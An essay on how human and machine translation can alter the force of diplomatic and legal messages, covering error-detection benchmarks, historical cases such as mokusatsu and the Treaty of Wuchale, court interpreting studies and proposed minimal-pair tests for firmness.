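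Translating the phrase correctly as "two comrades" would probably not have prevented the air strikes on its own, since McNamara told senators in 1968 that he would have gone ahead without the intercepts. But the mistranslation, "two ships," made weak evidence look strong. In its first summary, the NSA said the message confirmed the destroyers' claim to have sunk two torpedo boats, which the correct wording could not have done.

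### Programs that look for critical errors

Since 2021 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions for translation software, has also set contests in finding critical errors. A program receives an English sentence and its German translation and must say whether the translation contains at least one. WMT's *Shared Task* counts an error as critical if it misleads the reader and could have consequences for health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or money. The organisers sorted such errors into five categories:

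- names that the translation drops, adds or changes
- wrong numbers, dates, times or units
- a reversed negation or sentiment
- a new risk to health or safety
- abuse or profanity that the translation adds or removes

WMT's *Critical error categories and examples* gives an example of a critical error in which "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" is translated as "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus". A faithful translation of reckless travel advice is not an error, because the risk was already in the source.

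The five categories don't cover three rows of the ceasefire table. "Our patrol fired on yours" keeps the source's names and numbers and adds no "not", so a detector that checks only those categories could miss the error. There is no category for dropped conditions or for invented details, such as the helicopter, either.

Researchers usually score detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

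$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of bad translations that the detector flags, and $FN$ is the number it misses. $FP$ is the number of sound translations it flags, and $TN$ is the number it passes. A perfect detector scores 1 and a guesser scores about 0. Suppose 300 of 1,000 translations contain a critical error. A detector that catches 200 of them but also flags 100 sound ones scores 0.52. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that approved everything would be right 70% of the time, though it would score 0.

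The 2021 data are machine translations of Wikipedia comments, which three people labelled by majority vote. In *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) built a newer set with planted errors. They took English sentences published between August 2024 and August 2025 on GOV.UK and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and translated them into German with the commercial system DeepL. They then had GPT-4o insert one error, such as a changed number or a flipped negation, into each of half the translations. Language models checked every pair three times. People also verified the 1,000 test pairs but not the 8,000 training pairs.

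Two later studies tested detectors on both of these sets and on WMT's 2022 set. Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Can You Go?*, tested models with fewer than two billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested larger models. The table gives some of the models' MCC scores. Fine-tuning means extra training on labelled examples of the task.

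| Detector | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, instructions only | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, instructions only | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

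Small models matter to a delegation that cannot send its messages to a company's servers. Gemma 3 1B checks a sentence in under half a second on a laptop. Without fine-tuning it is nearly useless, and the smallest models in the study mostly missed wrong numbers and names, the errors a ceasefire monitor most needs to catch. Small differences in that study deserve little weight because fine-tuned Gemma's reported scores on SynCED-EnDe, 0.98 for identifying errors and 0.81 for identifying sound translations, cannot both be right on a set of 500 erroneous and 500 sound translations.

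Large models find almost all the planted errors but do badly on the 2021 set, where even the best scored about the same as the hypothetical detector that misses one error in three. One explanation is that translation systems make subtler errors than the ones GPT-4o planted. Another is that the 2021 labels are unreliable, in which case no detector could score well. This is plausible, since Gile's assessors disagreed widely about the errors in one short speech. Chopra and colleagues suggest both explanations but do not distinguish between them, which would take a new round of expert labelling.

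SynCED-EnDe may also be too easy for language models in particular, because language models wrote and screened its errors. Having generated the errors does not fully explain GPT-4o's score, since Llama scored slightly higher. But if the screening removed errors that models tend to overlook, the dataset cannot be used to measure how often models miss them.

The instructions also affect the results. In their tuned instructions, Chopra and colleagues told the models to approve a translation when uncertain. On the 2021 set, the open model GPT-OSS-120B's score for identifying errors, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 with a short instruction to 0.17 with the tuned one. The tuned instruction differed in other ways too, so the default may not be the only cause. Still, approving when uncertain is the wrong default for messages between enemies, because a missed error may do much more harm than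 a false alarm, which takes a linguist a few minutes to check.

### What has improved

Negation used to be a standard example of a machine translation error. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Hossain and colleagues that found it a persistent source of error across language directions. Early neural systems were also known for inventing fluent sentences with no basis in the source. The 2026 paper's own English–Greek experiment suggests that automatic checks now catch most errors of both kinds, at least when the errors are planted deliberately.

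Two translation experts copied correct Greek translations and introduced one error into each copy, making 1,850 minimal pairs. A program passed a pair if it scored the correct version higher, so guessing would pass 50% of pairs. The researchers tested COMETKiwi, a program trained to estimate translation quality from only the source text and its translation. They also tested five embedding models, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

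| Planted error | COMETKiwi | Five embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 99% | 90–95% |
| Exchanged roles | 99% | 69–88% |
| Invented statement | 99% | 85–100% |
| Name | 99% | 93–99% |
| Number | 89% | 97–99% |
| Date or time | 72% | 93–100% |

COMETKiwi gave the version with the wrong date a higher score in about one pair out of four, though only 75 pairs tested dates. The embedding models handled dates well but often missed errors in who did what to whom. Using COMETKiwi and an embedding model together is therefore a better check than using either alone.

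These figures all describe how well programs find errors. None of the four studies measures how often a strong current model makes errors when it translates. The closest figure comes from the 2021 training set, where annotators found a critical error in about 28% of the translations. Those were translations of informal Wikipedia comments by systems from before 2021, so the 28% is weak evidence of how often a current model would make critical errors when translating a diplomatic note. GPT-4o is also old, and newer models probably detect more errors than it did.

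Numbers and dates are easier to check than negations, names and roles. A short script that compares the digits in the source and the target would catch every case where 14 becomes 40, without using a model. It would also wrongly flag a Persian translation that correctly converts 6 May to 16 Ordibehesht, and it would miss a swap of roles, such as "your patrol fired on ours" becoming "our patrol fired on yours".

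## Threats, promises and refusals

A rendering can get every name, number and negation right and still change the force of the message, for example by turning a warning into a threat. Suppose a country buys gas through a rival's pipeline, has fallen behind on its payments and has asked for more time. The rival could send any of these replies:

| Reply | Act | Who would bring the outcome about |
|---|---|---|
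| "If you do not pay, we will close the pipeline on Friday." | Threat | The writer |
| "If you do not pay, the operator will close the pipeline on Friday." | Warning | Somebody else |
| "The pipeline will probably close on Friday." | Prediction | Left open |
| "If you pay, we will keep the pipeline open after Friday." | Offer | The writer |
| "We will not keep the pipeline open after Friday." | Refusal, because the reader had asked for more time | The writer |

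A threat and an offer can describe nearly the same bargain. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a threat leaves the listener worse off than the normal course of events would, while an offer leaves her better off. Closing a pipeline is a punishment if the gas normally flows, but keeping it open is a favour if the contract ends on Friday anyway. A translator who doesn't know the contract may not be able to tell whether she is translating a threat or an offer.

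The wording gives some clues to whether a statement is a threat, but none is reliable by itself. "I promise you will regret this" is a threat, even though its verb is "promise". The subject of the sentence often matters more than the verb because it shows who controls the outcome, but some languages let a writer leave it out. A Chinese sentence can read, word for word, "not pay, then stop gas". The English translator has to choose between "we will stop the gas", which is a threat, and "the gas will stop", which is a warning.

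Set phrases are harder because their force comes from how people have used them before. "Don't say we didn't warn you" sounds like grumbling in English. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, printed the Chinese equivalent before the border war with India in 1962 and again before the invasion of Vietnam in 1979, so Chinese readers treat it as a serious threat. Linguists call it pragmatic failure when an English reader takes the phrase for grumbling. Abbaschian attributes such failures to differences between languages in the conventions for requesting, refusing and warning.

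### Mokusatsu

The best-known story about a mistranslated refusal is probably false. On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" otherwise. Two days later a reporter asked the Japanese prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, about it. American monitors picked up a Japanese news agency's transmission of his answer, and the U.S. State Department's *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki* gives their translation. In it, Suzuki called the declaration a rehash of an earlier Allied statement, saw no important value in it, and said his government could only "ignore it entirely" and "resolutely fight for the successful conclusion of this war".

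The Japanese word translated as "ignore" was *mokusatsu*, which combines the characters for silence and killing. American leaders read the answer as a rejection, and on 6 August an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. In 1950 Kazuo Kawai, who taught Far Eastern history at Stanford, argued that Suzuki had meant only to withhold comment and that a correct translation would have prevented the bombing. Magazines and popular books repeated the idea.

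Naimushin (2021), in *Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations*, calls this a myth. The standard Japanese–English dictionary of the time defined the word as "take no notice of, ignore" and "treat with silent contempt". Its publisher added a milder sense, "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", only in 1954. The Allies also did not depend on one word. The day before Suzuki spoke, the same news agency had reported that the government would ignore the declaration and fight to the end, and the *New York Times* had printed the report.

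Naimushin goes too far when he writes that "ignore" and "withhold comment" send the same message. On its own, "we withhold comment" postpones the answer that "we ignore it" gives. But Suzuki went on to say that Japan would fight until it won, so his statement is a refusal in either translation, though "withhold comment" would have given it a milder tone.

The best evidence for the popular story comes from the news agency's own translator, who also wrote "ignore". He attended the press conference and remembered Suzuki saying "no comment". He later said he should have translated it that way, but that nobody in Japan then knew the expression. He was probably referring to the English phrase. Naimushin takes "the expression" to mean *mokusatsu* and concludes that the Japanese word was unfamiliar, but it had been in the dictionary since 1918. The translator's memory is some evidence that Suzuki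 meant "no comment", but Suzuki's remarks to his own side suggest otherwise. Richard Frank, in *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, quotes Suzuki telling cabinet advisers that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do".

The timing is also evidence against the story. The order authorizing the bomb went out on 25 July, before the Allies published the declaration, and allowed its use after about 3 August. Frank points out that Washington could still have canceled the order if Japan had accepted the terms. But a reply of "no comment" would not have been an acceptance, and the declaration had warned that the Allies would "brook no delay".

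Most modern historians accept that the Allies understood Suzuki, though they still disagree about other aspects of the bombing. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2023), in *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, argues that President Truman had alternatives and rejected them for political reasons, partly because he wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union could join it. In an earlier book, Hasegawa also maintained that Japan never rejected the declaration, because it made no formal reply. Frank answers that failing to reply to a demand for an immediate answer is a rejection. They disagree about the force of Suzuki's words, that is, whether a prime minister's remark to reporters, with no diplomatic note behind it, amounts to a government's refusal.

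The Soviet declaration of war, which the U.S. State Department also published, states that Japan had refused the Allied demand. This is weak evidence of a refusal, since the Soviet government wanted a reason to attack.

The popular story has survived partly because people who repeat it don't check it. A 1968 essay from the National Security Agency's technical journal, now available as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Mokusatsu*, tells it as fact and accuses the "unknown translator" of a "horrible disservice". Naimushin identifies the writer as Harry Rosenbluh, a linguist at the agency. Rosenbluh counts Stalin among the leaders who issued the declaration, although the Soviet Union had no part in it. He puts the decision to drop the bomb after Suzuki's answer and leaves out Suzuki's promise to fight on. He faults the translator for not mentioning a second meaning, but he quotes the 1954 edition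 of a dictionary, which the translator could not have seen. His notes cite a popular history and an unsigned magazine article. His advice to tell the reader when a word has two meanings is still sound.

Anyone who uses a historical case as evidence about translation should first find the original words and the version the decision-maker read, then check that the decision came afterwards. This matters in practice because famous anecdotes are an obvious source of test questions for translation systems. A test based on the popular story would mark "ignore" as a critical error and reward a model for "withhold comment", which makes a refusal look like a delay.

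### "We will bury you"

On 18 November 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Western ambassadors at a reception in Moscow that history was on the Soviet side whether they liked it or not. Then he added "*My vas pokhoronim*". His interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, translated this literally as "We will bury you". Western audiences heard a threat. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising earlier that month, and Khrushchev commanded nuclear weapons.

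The Russian phrase can also be a boast about outliving someone. This Day in Quotes' *“We will bury you!” (Or something like that.)*, a page on a quotations blog, gives "We will outlast you" and "We will be present at your funeral" as possible meanings. On that reading, Khrushchev was predicting that capitalism would collapse from its own faults and communism would outlast it. He explained it this way himself in Yugoslavia in 1963, saying that no one would use a shovel and that the West's own working class would do the burying. He was borrowing from the *Communist Manifesto*, in which Marx and Engels wrote that the bourgeoisie produces its own gravediggers.

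The explanation came too late to change how Americans heard the phrase. When Khrushchev toured the United States in 1959, Los Angeles mayor Norris Poulson told him at a banquet that he would never bury America. Khrushchev put aside his prepared speech and replied angrily, as Sukhodrev recalled in an interview with the Los Angeles Times (1989).

Language Log's *We Will Bury You*, a post on a linguistics blog, discusses whether Sukhodrev made a mistake and quotes a writer who got almost the same words, "we bury you", from Google Translate. Critics can say that the translation kept the words but turned a prediction into a threat. In Sukhodrev's defence, English has the same double meaning. "She has buried three husbands" normally means she outlived them, so an English listener could have heard the boast too. "We will outlast you" would have removed the threatening reading, which Khrushchev may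 have enjoyed leaving open in front of those ambassadors.

Khrushchev's explanation is only evidence of what he intended, and by then he had reason to sound less dangerous. Whether the interpreter translated him well depends on what Russian listeners understood that evening. If they also heard a threat, the translation was good and Khrushchev was careless. Nobody seems to have asked them, so the case is a useful illustration but can't show that literal translation fails.

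Accounts of Khrushchev's remark differ even on its setting. EBSCO's reference article *Khrushchev at the United Nations Claims, “We Will Bury You!”* places it in New York in October 1960, with Khrushchev pounding a shoe on his desk.

### A greeting and an arrest

In a clearer case from October 2017, a machine translation turned a greeting into an apparent threat. Israeli police in the West Bank arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that said "good morning". According to The Times of Israel's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017), they relied on an automatic translation and thought he had written "hurt them" and was planning an attack. A police spokeswoman confirmed that officers arrested him "on suspicion of incitement" and released him shortly afterwards.

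Other details come from the newspaper *Haaretz*, and the police would neither confirm nor deny them. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* repeats *Haaretz*'s account that the man had posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked, and that Facebook's software translated his greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

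The software turned a greeting, which is an expressive in speech-act terms, into a directive, a call for others to do something. The photograph probably made things worse, because the bulldozer from the man's workplace looks like a weapon when the text reads "attack them" instead of "good morning". The officers could not see that the translation was wrong, and it matched a danger they were already watching for. The worker could not correct it before the arrest because he did not know that anyone was translating him.

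Facebook's 2017 system is poor evidence of how current models translate a common greeting. The arrest is better evidence about police procedure, since anyone who read Arabic could have quickly cleared the man by checking the original post.

### Urgency in thirty languages

The force of a request depends partly on how soon the speaker wants it done. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether translation preserves urgency. They used GPT-4o-mini to write short disaster messages, picked 100 by hand, and translated them into 29 languages with a small version of Meta's NLLB-200 translation model. They then collected ratings on a six-step scale from "Not Urgent" to "Critical".

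The human raters were eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each student rated half the messages in English and the other half in translation. A version of Llama 3.2 with only one billion parameters rated the messages in all 30 languages, with the instructions translated too.

The researchers report that people gave similar ratings whatever the language, while the model's ratings varied widely. One message reported a major gas leak in a residential area and called for evacuation teams at once:

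| Language of the message | Llama's rating |
|---|---|
| English | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical |
| Spanish | High |
| Chinese | Medium |
| Marathi | Low |
| Amharic | Not Urgent |

The model's ratings were poor even within one language. In Spanish, it rated a tornado that had devastated a city centre "Low" and winds that might cause minor damage "Critical". It gave a usable rating for at least 80% of the messages in only 14 of the 30 languages.

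The translations changed some of the messages, although Ticona and Anastasopoulos describe the ratings as ratings of identical text. The English message about the winds ends with a request for help securing loose objects and trimming trees, but the Marathi version stops after the forecast and leaves out the request. Another English message warns that rivers are rising and tells its readers to "open community shelters". The Spanish version has *abriendo*, "opening", which makes it sound as if somebody is already doing so. A Spanish-speaking official could conclude that there was nothing left to do.

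The study therefore combines the translator's errors with the judge's, and its design can't separate them. The evidence that people are steady is also limited. It covers four languages, none of them among those where translation is weakest, and the percentages in the text don't clearly match those in the chart. Larger models are very likely better judges than this one. Still, the study found that a model's opinion of a message can depend on the language it reads. This matters for testing because a model judge may report a change in force that the translator didn't make, or miss a real one.

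### Asking readers to name the act

Comparing readers of the source with readers of the translation or summary can test force directly if each group names the act the writer is performing, such as a threat, promise or refusal. Nobody should see both versions, because a reader who has seen the source will read its meaning into the other version. Both groups also need the earlier messages, since "We will not keep the pipeline open" is a refusal only if somebody has asked for it to stay open.

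Suppose a message reads "If the flights continue, there will be shooting", and the translator writes "If the flights continue, we will shoot". A hundred people read each version and choose a label:

| Act | Readers of the source | Readers of the rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 45% | 75% |
| Warning | 35% | 15% |
| Prediction | 10% | 5% |
| Cannot tell | 10% | 5% |

The total variation distance is 0.30. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.08 on average, so the shift is real. With only 20 readers in each group, chance would produce about 0.18, so a ministry that can't find more readers than that should test many sentences and look for a pattern across them.

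Since a label such as "threat" may not translate exactly, the organisers can ask concrete questions instead:

- Who would do the shooting?
- What does the writer want you to do?
- What will happen if you do nothing?
- Has the writer turned down something you asked for?

The answers are enough to classify most of the acts in the pipeline table. Someone who answers "they would" to the first question and "stop the flights" to the second has recognized a threat, even if she wouldn't use that word.

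The test also needs to check that its readers notice changes in force. The organisers can plant minimal pairs, in which one rendering keeps the force of the original and the other changes it, for example from a warning to a threat. If readers give both renderings the same label, they are not reading closely enough for a small distance to show that force was preserved.

A language model could label thousands of messages overnight, which no panel of linguists can do. Before relying on its labels, the organisers should have people and the model label the same sample in each language. Agreement in English is not enough, since Llama rated the gas leak sensibly in English but dismissed it in Amharic.

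## Obligations, hedges and politeness

A reader who recognizes a sentence as a promise must still judge how firmly it commits the writer. "We may reduce our patrols" and "We shall reduce our patrols" both describe something the writer could do later, but a commander who mistook the first for the second might withdraw his own troops and get nothing in return. English expresses much of this firmness through a few verbs, which can be ranked from weak to strong.

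| Wording | What the ministry has committed itself to | What the embassy can say if no notice comes |
|---|---|---|
| "The Ministry may notify your embassy before exercises." | Nothing | Nothing |
| "The Ministry should notify your embassy before exercises." | A standard it accepts but does not promise to meet | That this was disappointing |
| "The Ministry will notify your embassy before exercises." | A stated intention, which most readers take as a promise | That the ministry broke its word |
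| "The Ministry shall notify your embassy before exercises." | In a treaty, a legal duty | That the ministry broke the treaty |

Other words can move a statement up or down this scale without changing the verb. The linguist George Lakoff described hedges in 1973 as words used "to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". *Hedges in Bidirectional Translations of Publicity-Oriented Documents* (Jiang and Zhang, 2023) divides them into approximators, which make the claim itself less precise ("some", "about", "almost"), and shields, which distance the speaker from the claim ("we believe", "according to"). "The Ministry will, as far as possible, try to notify your embassy" is a weaker promise than the plain "will" in the table.

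Politeness usually softens a demand, but diplomats also write ultimatums in courteous language, and their counterparts know it. A translator who drops the courtesy makes the ultimatum ruder than its author intended, and one who treats the courtesy as weakness may soften its deadline.

Languages mark degrees of obligation differently. Chinese treaties normally use *ying* where the English has "shall", but in everyday Chinese the same word means "should". French treaties often state a duty in the plain present tense, so "the parties notify" is as binding as "the parties shall notify". A translator therefore needs to know what kind of document she is reading to judge how firm its wording is.

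### Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale

On 2 May 1889, the Ethiopian ruler Menelik II signed a treaty of friendship at Wuchale with Italy, which had occupied neighbouring Eritrea. Count Pietro Antonelli signed for the Italian king. The treaty had twenty articles, written in Amharic and Italian, and one of them declared that the two versions agreed perfectly and had equal authority.

The Amharic and Italian texts disagreed in Article 17, which dealt with Ethiopia's relations with other governments. In the Amharic text the emperor could use the Italian government's help in such dealings, which was convenient for a country without embassies in Europe. In the Italian text he "consents" to use the Italian government for all of them. Italy read this as a duty to deal with other governments only through Rome, so a "may" in Amharic had become something close to a "shall" in Italian.

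The Italian verb "consents" does not look like a "shall", but it creates a duty here because it stands in a treaty and the article covers every dealing with every government. A checker who compared only the obvious modal verbs could have missed the difference from the Amharic. The Amharic text could have expressed the obligation, unlike the Māori text at Waitangi, which lacked an equivalent for "sovereignty".

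In October 1889 Italy notified the other European powers of the article, in effect claiming Ethiopia as a protectorate, a state whose foreign relations another state controls. Menelik discovered the claim when he wrote to European monarchs himself and they referred him to Italy. He protested, and in 1893 he renounced the treaty. War broke out in January 1895, and the Italians, advancing from Eritrea, won the first battles. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, an Ethiopian army of at least 73,000 defeated an Italian-led force of fewer than 18,000. About 6,000 of the Italian-led force died, and the Ethiopians captured nearly 4,000 more. The peace treaty of October 1896 cancelled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognized Ethiopia as independent.

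This case is much better evidence about translation than the *mokusatsu* story. Both texts survive, and Italy acted on the Italian one after the signing. But Italy wanted an empire in the region anyway, and a matching pair of texts might only have delayed the war. The mistranslation gave Rome a signed document to show other governments, and Menelik would probably have refused to sign it if the Amharic text had matched. Historians still disagree about whether Antonelli knew that the texts differed.

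### "Acknowledges" in Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have lived with a similar mismatch since 1979 without fighting over it. In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese text uses *renshi dao*, "to be aware of" or "to realize", and neither verb commits the speaker to agreeing.

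In the English text of the communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China on 1 January 1979, the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledges the Chinese position" on Taiwan. An American reader sees "acknowledges" as deliberately weaker than "recognizes". The Chinese text uses *chengren* for both. This is the normal word for recognizing a government, so a Chinese reader can conclude that Washington accepted Beijing's position on Taiwan as fully as it accepted Beijing's government.

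Senator Jacob Javits raised the difference between the English and Chinese texts in February 1979, when the Senate was considering the law that would govern relations with Taiwan. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, answered that "we regard the English text as being the binding text" and that the word "acknowledge" was decisive for the United States. Christopher's statement to his own legislature settles what the American government thinks it promised, but not what the Chinese text says.

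In ordinary Chinese, *chengren* can also mean to admit or acknowledge, so it is not plainly a wrong translation. But the English text distinguishes "acknowledges" from "recognizes", and the Chinese text uses *chengren* for both. Someone who checked only "acknowledges" against a dictionary would miss the problem. Whether the negotiators were content to leave the matter open is a question about deliberate ambiguity. For firmness, the important difference is that the Americans knew about the gap within weeks, while Menelik learned of his from other governments.

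### Witnesses, interpreters and jurors

Research on court interpreting offers the best experimental evidence that small changes of manner affect listeners. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson recorded more than a hundred hours of Spanish–English court proceedings for her book *The Bilingual Courtroom*, and also ran experiments in which mock jurors judged interpreted testimony. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) used Spanish testimony with an English interpretation. Interpreters could make a witness sound more or less polite than he had been, and this changed what the mock jurors thought of him.

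The Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures*, an online course, summarizes a 1996 article by Gibbons and Grabau on how jurors rate witnesses whose Spanish an interpreter puts into English:

| What the interpreter does | How jurors see the witness |
|---|---|
| Adds "sir" or "ma'am" | More favourably |
| Uses more formal English than the witness's Spanish | More favourably |
| Uses the passive voice | As less intelligent or less trustworthy |
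| Adds hedges, or words like "well" | As less certain |

The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. *Well…ah…* (Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues, 2000) gives a size for hedges. Hispanic jurors heard a prosecution witness testify either in English or in Spanish with an English interpretation, and the witness either hedged and hesitated throughout or did not. The language of the testimony made no difference to the verdicts. Among jurors who heard the interpreted Spanish testimony, 47% convicted when the witness spoke without hedges and hesitations, and 34% convicted when he used them.

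The gap is 13 points, or about one juror in eight. An interpreter who tidied up a hesitant prosecution witness's testimony could therefore make a conviction more likely while translating every fact correctly. However, the effect depended on which language was the juror's stronger one, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance with 50 jurors in each group, though rarely with 200. The experiment also changed hedges and hesitations together, so its results don't separate the effect of "I think" from that of "um". *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) reported similar results from an earlier simulated trial. Speakers who used few hedges and hesitations made the best impression, and the amount they used affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was.

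These experiments measured how hedges affect listeners, not how often interpreters lose them. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the interpreters in *Specialised Experts in Court*. In their experiment, 50 professional Mandarin–English interpreters in Australia each interpreted a simulated drug-trafficking trial over Zoom. They were randomly assigned to consecutive or simultaneous interpreting, with sound only or with video as well. Two raters scored ten features of manner, including hedges, fillers such as "um", changes of politeness, and discourse markers (words like "so" and "well" that steer a conversation). Interpreters got full marks for keeping the force of a witness's *wo juede* ("I think") and none for cutting it.

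Consecutive interpreters scored higher than simultaneous ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Scores also rose with years of experience, with correlations of about 0.4. Certification made no measurable difference, but 48 of the 50 interpreters held the same certificate, so the experiment could hardly have detected one. Yi and colleagues describe the effect of video as not significant, but they report a p-value of 0.016, which most researchers would call significant.

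All these scores combine the ten features, so the experiment gives no separate rate for hedges. The interpreters' accounts do suggest why hedges disappear. Most of the interpreters (82%) said they would reproduce such features, but one who interpreted simultaneously said they went by in a split second. A less experienced interpreter left out many of the "likes" and "uhs" because she was unsure whether they mattered.

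A foreign minister probably depends less on an interpreter's manner than a juror does, though none of the experiments tested anyone like her. Jurors hear testimony once, usually know nothing about the witness, and have to decide whether to believe him. A foreign minister has a file on the other side, lawyers who look for "shall" and "should", and often the original text with a linguist to read it. She may also expect a rival to sound confident whatever he feels.

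Professional training doesn't remove the effect, though. Judges are more likely to excuse a prospective juror who sounds less sure that he can be fair, even when nothing else about him differs. Staff can help only when there is time to consult them, and Johnson answered Kosygin in June 1967 before the official translation was ready. A leader in that position is more like the jurors than like a treaty lawyer. The 13-point shift can't be assumed for negotiators, however, because nobody knows how much hedges affect their judgement, if at all.

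### What translators and models do to firmness

Human translators also change hedges, so they are an imperfect standard. Jiang and Zhang compared the Chinese premier's annual reports with their official English translations (ten reports in all) and five United Nations annual reports with their Chinese versions. From English into Chinese, the translators kept 324 of 331 hedges. From Chinese into English, about 84% of the hedges in the study's tally were unchanged, and the translators added 60, altered 51 and dropped 8.

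Some changes plainly served the government. A Chinese report spoke of unhealthy tendencies in "the departments and trades", and the English version limited them to "some departments and trades". A budget of "more than 30 billion yuan" became "around 30 billion yuan", which is easier to keep to. When the UN warned that organized crime "can derail" peace efforts, Jiang and Zhang read the Chinese translation as saying that it "will". The Chinese word, *hui*, can mean anything from "is liable to" to "will", so the change is probably smaller than the back-translation makes it look.

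For language models, the most detailed evidence concerns politeness. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) used messages between Wikipedia editors that native speakers had rated for politeness from 0 to 1. "This has already been debated to death" scored 0.02, and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" scored 0.47. They trained a scoring program for each language and used it to score translated messages. Scores for translations from English clustered around the middle of the scale. The standard deviation was 0.20 for messages written in Japanese but 0.09 for translations into Japanese. It was also lower for translations into Chinese (0.13, compared with 0.20 for original messages) and Spanish (0.17, compared with 0.23).

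If translation narrows the range of politeness, an angry protest and a warm thank-you in a hostile exchange would sound more alike. Some of the measured narrowing may come from the scoring programs, which could give middling scores to text unlike their training data. The comparison is also between translations and different messages, not the same ones, and the tested systems, including GPT-4 and Google Translate, are old. It is more worrying that the translation-quality score COMETKiwi did not rise when style was better preserved. Telling the model to preserve the style raised the correlation between source and target politeness from 0.53 to 0.60, and adding well-chosen examples of native writing raised it to 0.70, but the COMETKiwi score stayed at about 0.78.

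Jiang, Lv and Zhang compared English translations of Chinese diplomatic spokespersons' remarks by ChatGPT, Google Translate and official translators. ChatGPT's translations were more informal than the other two, and expressed more attitude and judgement than the official ones. This is hard to reconcile with a general drift towards neutrality, although the two studies measured different features in different kinds of text.

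*A tale of two 'contexts'*, by Gao and Wang, compares how GPT-4o and human interpreters handled modal verbs, among other features, in Chinese speeches to the UN General Assembly from 2008 to 2023. According to Asia Research News, apparently describing the same research, the model was more literal, and the interpreters adjusted modal verbs to the context more than it did. One interpreter called vaccination "our powerful weapon" where the model had "a powerful weapon". Between rivals, the literal model might be the safer of the two, though readers tend to assume that such adjustments show skill. An interpreter who turns a speaker's "should" into a "must" because the context seems to call for it has changed a policy.

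The wording of the instruction can also change the result. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five American work emails into Japanese, using a bare request to translate, a description of the recipient, or guidance on Japanese business manners. Fifty native speakers then rated the tone. Tailored instructions could make the emails fit Japanese norms better. That helps an employee asking for a deadline extension, but the guidance is meant to soften refusals and disagreements, so it is unsuitable for a government that wants its refusal to be clear.

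*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT, Claude and other models use "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people do, but often use formal words such as "cannot" as much as people do or more. If they do the same when translating, a rebuke between neighbours would read more like a regulation. Nobody has shown that they do. The study covered stories, essays and answers to questions, not translations.

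None of this work counts how often a model turns "should" into "shall", or drops an "as far as possible", in messages between governments, so the evidence on the main point is thin. The newest model tested as a translator is GPT-4.5, from early 2025. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tests a more basic skill, whether models can tell "may" as permission from "may" as possibility. It covers only "may" and "must" in English, and no model above 6.9 billion parameters.

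### A minimal-pair test for firmness

A ministry could use minimal pairs to test for itself whether a model preserves firmness. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) traces their use in machine translation to a 2017 paper by Sennrich, who used them to check agreement and polarity. To test firmness, a drafter would vary the source text, writing perhaps 40 sentences of the kind the channel carries, each in four versions with "may", "should", "will" and "shall", and adding a hedge or a courteous opening to some. Lawyers who work in the other language would do the same in that language, since a model may preserve firmness in one direction and lose it in the other.

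The model translates each sentence in a separate session so that it can't compare the versions. Each sentence appears in a realistic letter or treaty so that the model can tell which meaning of *ying* fits the document. Comparing the wording of the translations is a quick check that needs no readers. If the "should" and "shall" versions are worded identically, the model has lost the distinction, as the 1979 Chinese text did with "acknowledges" and "recognizes".

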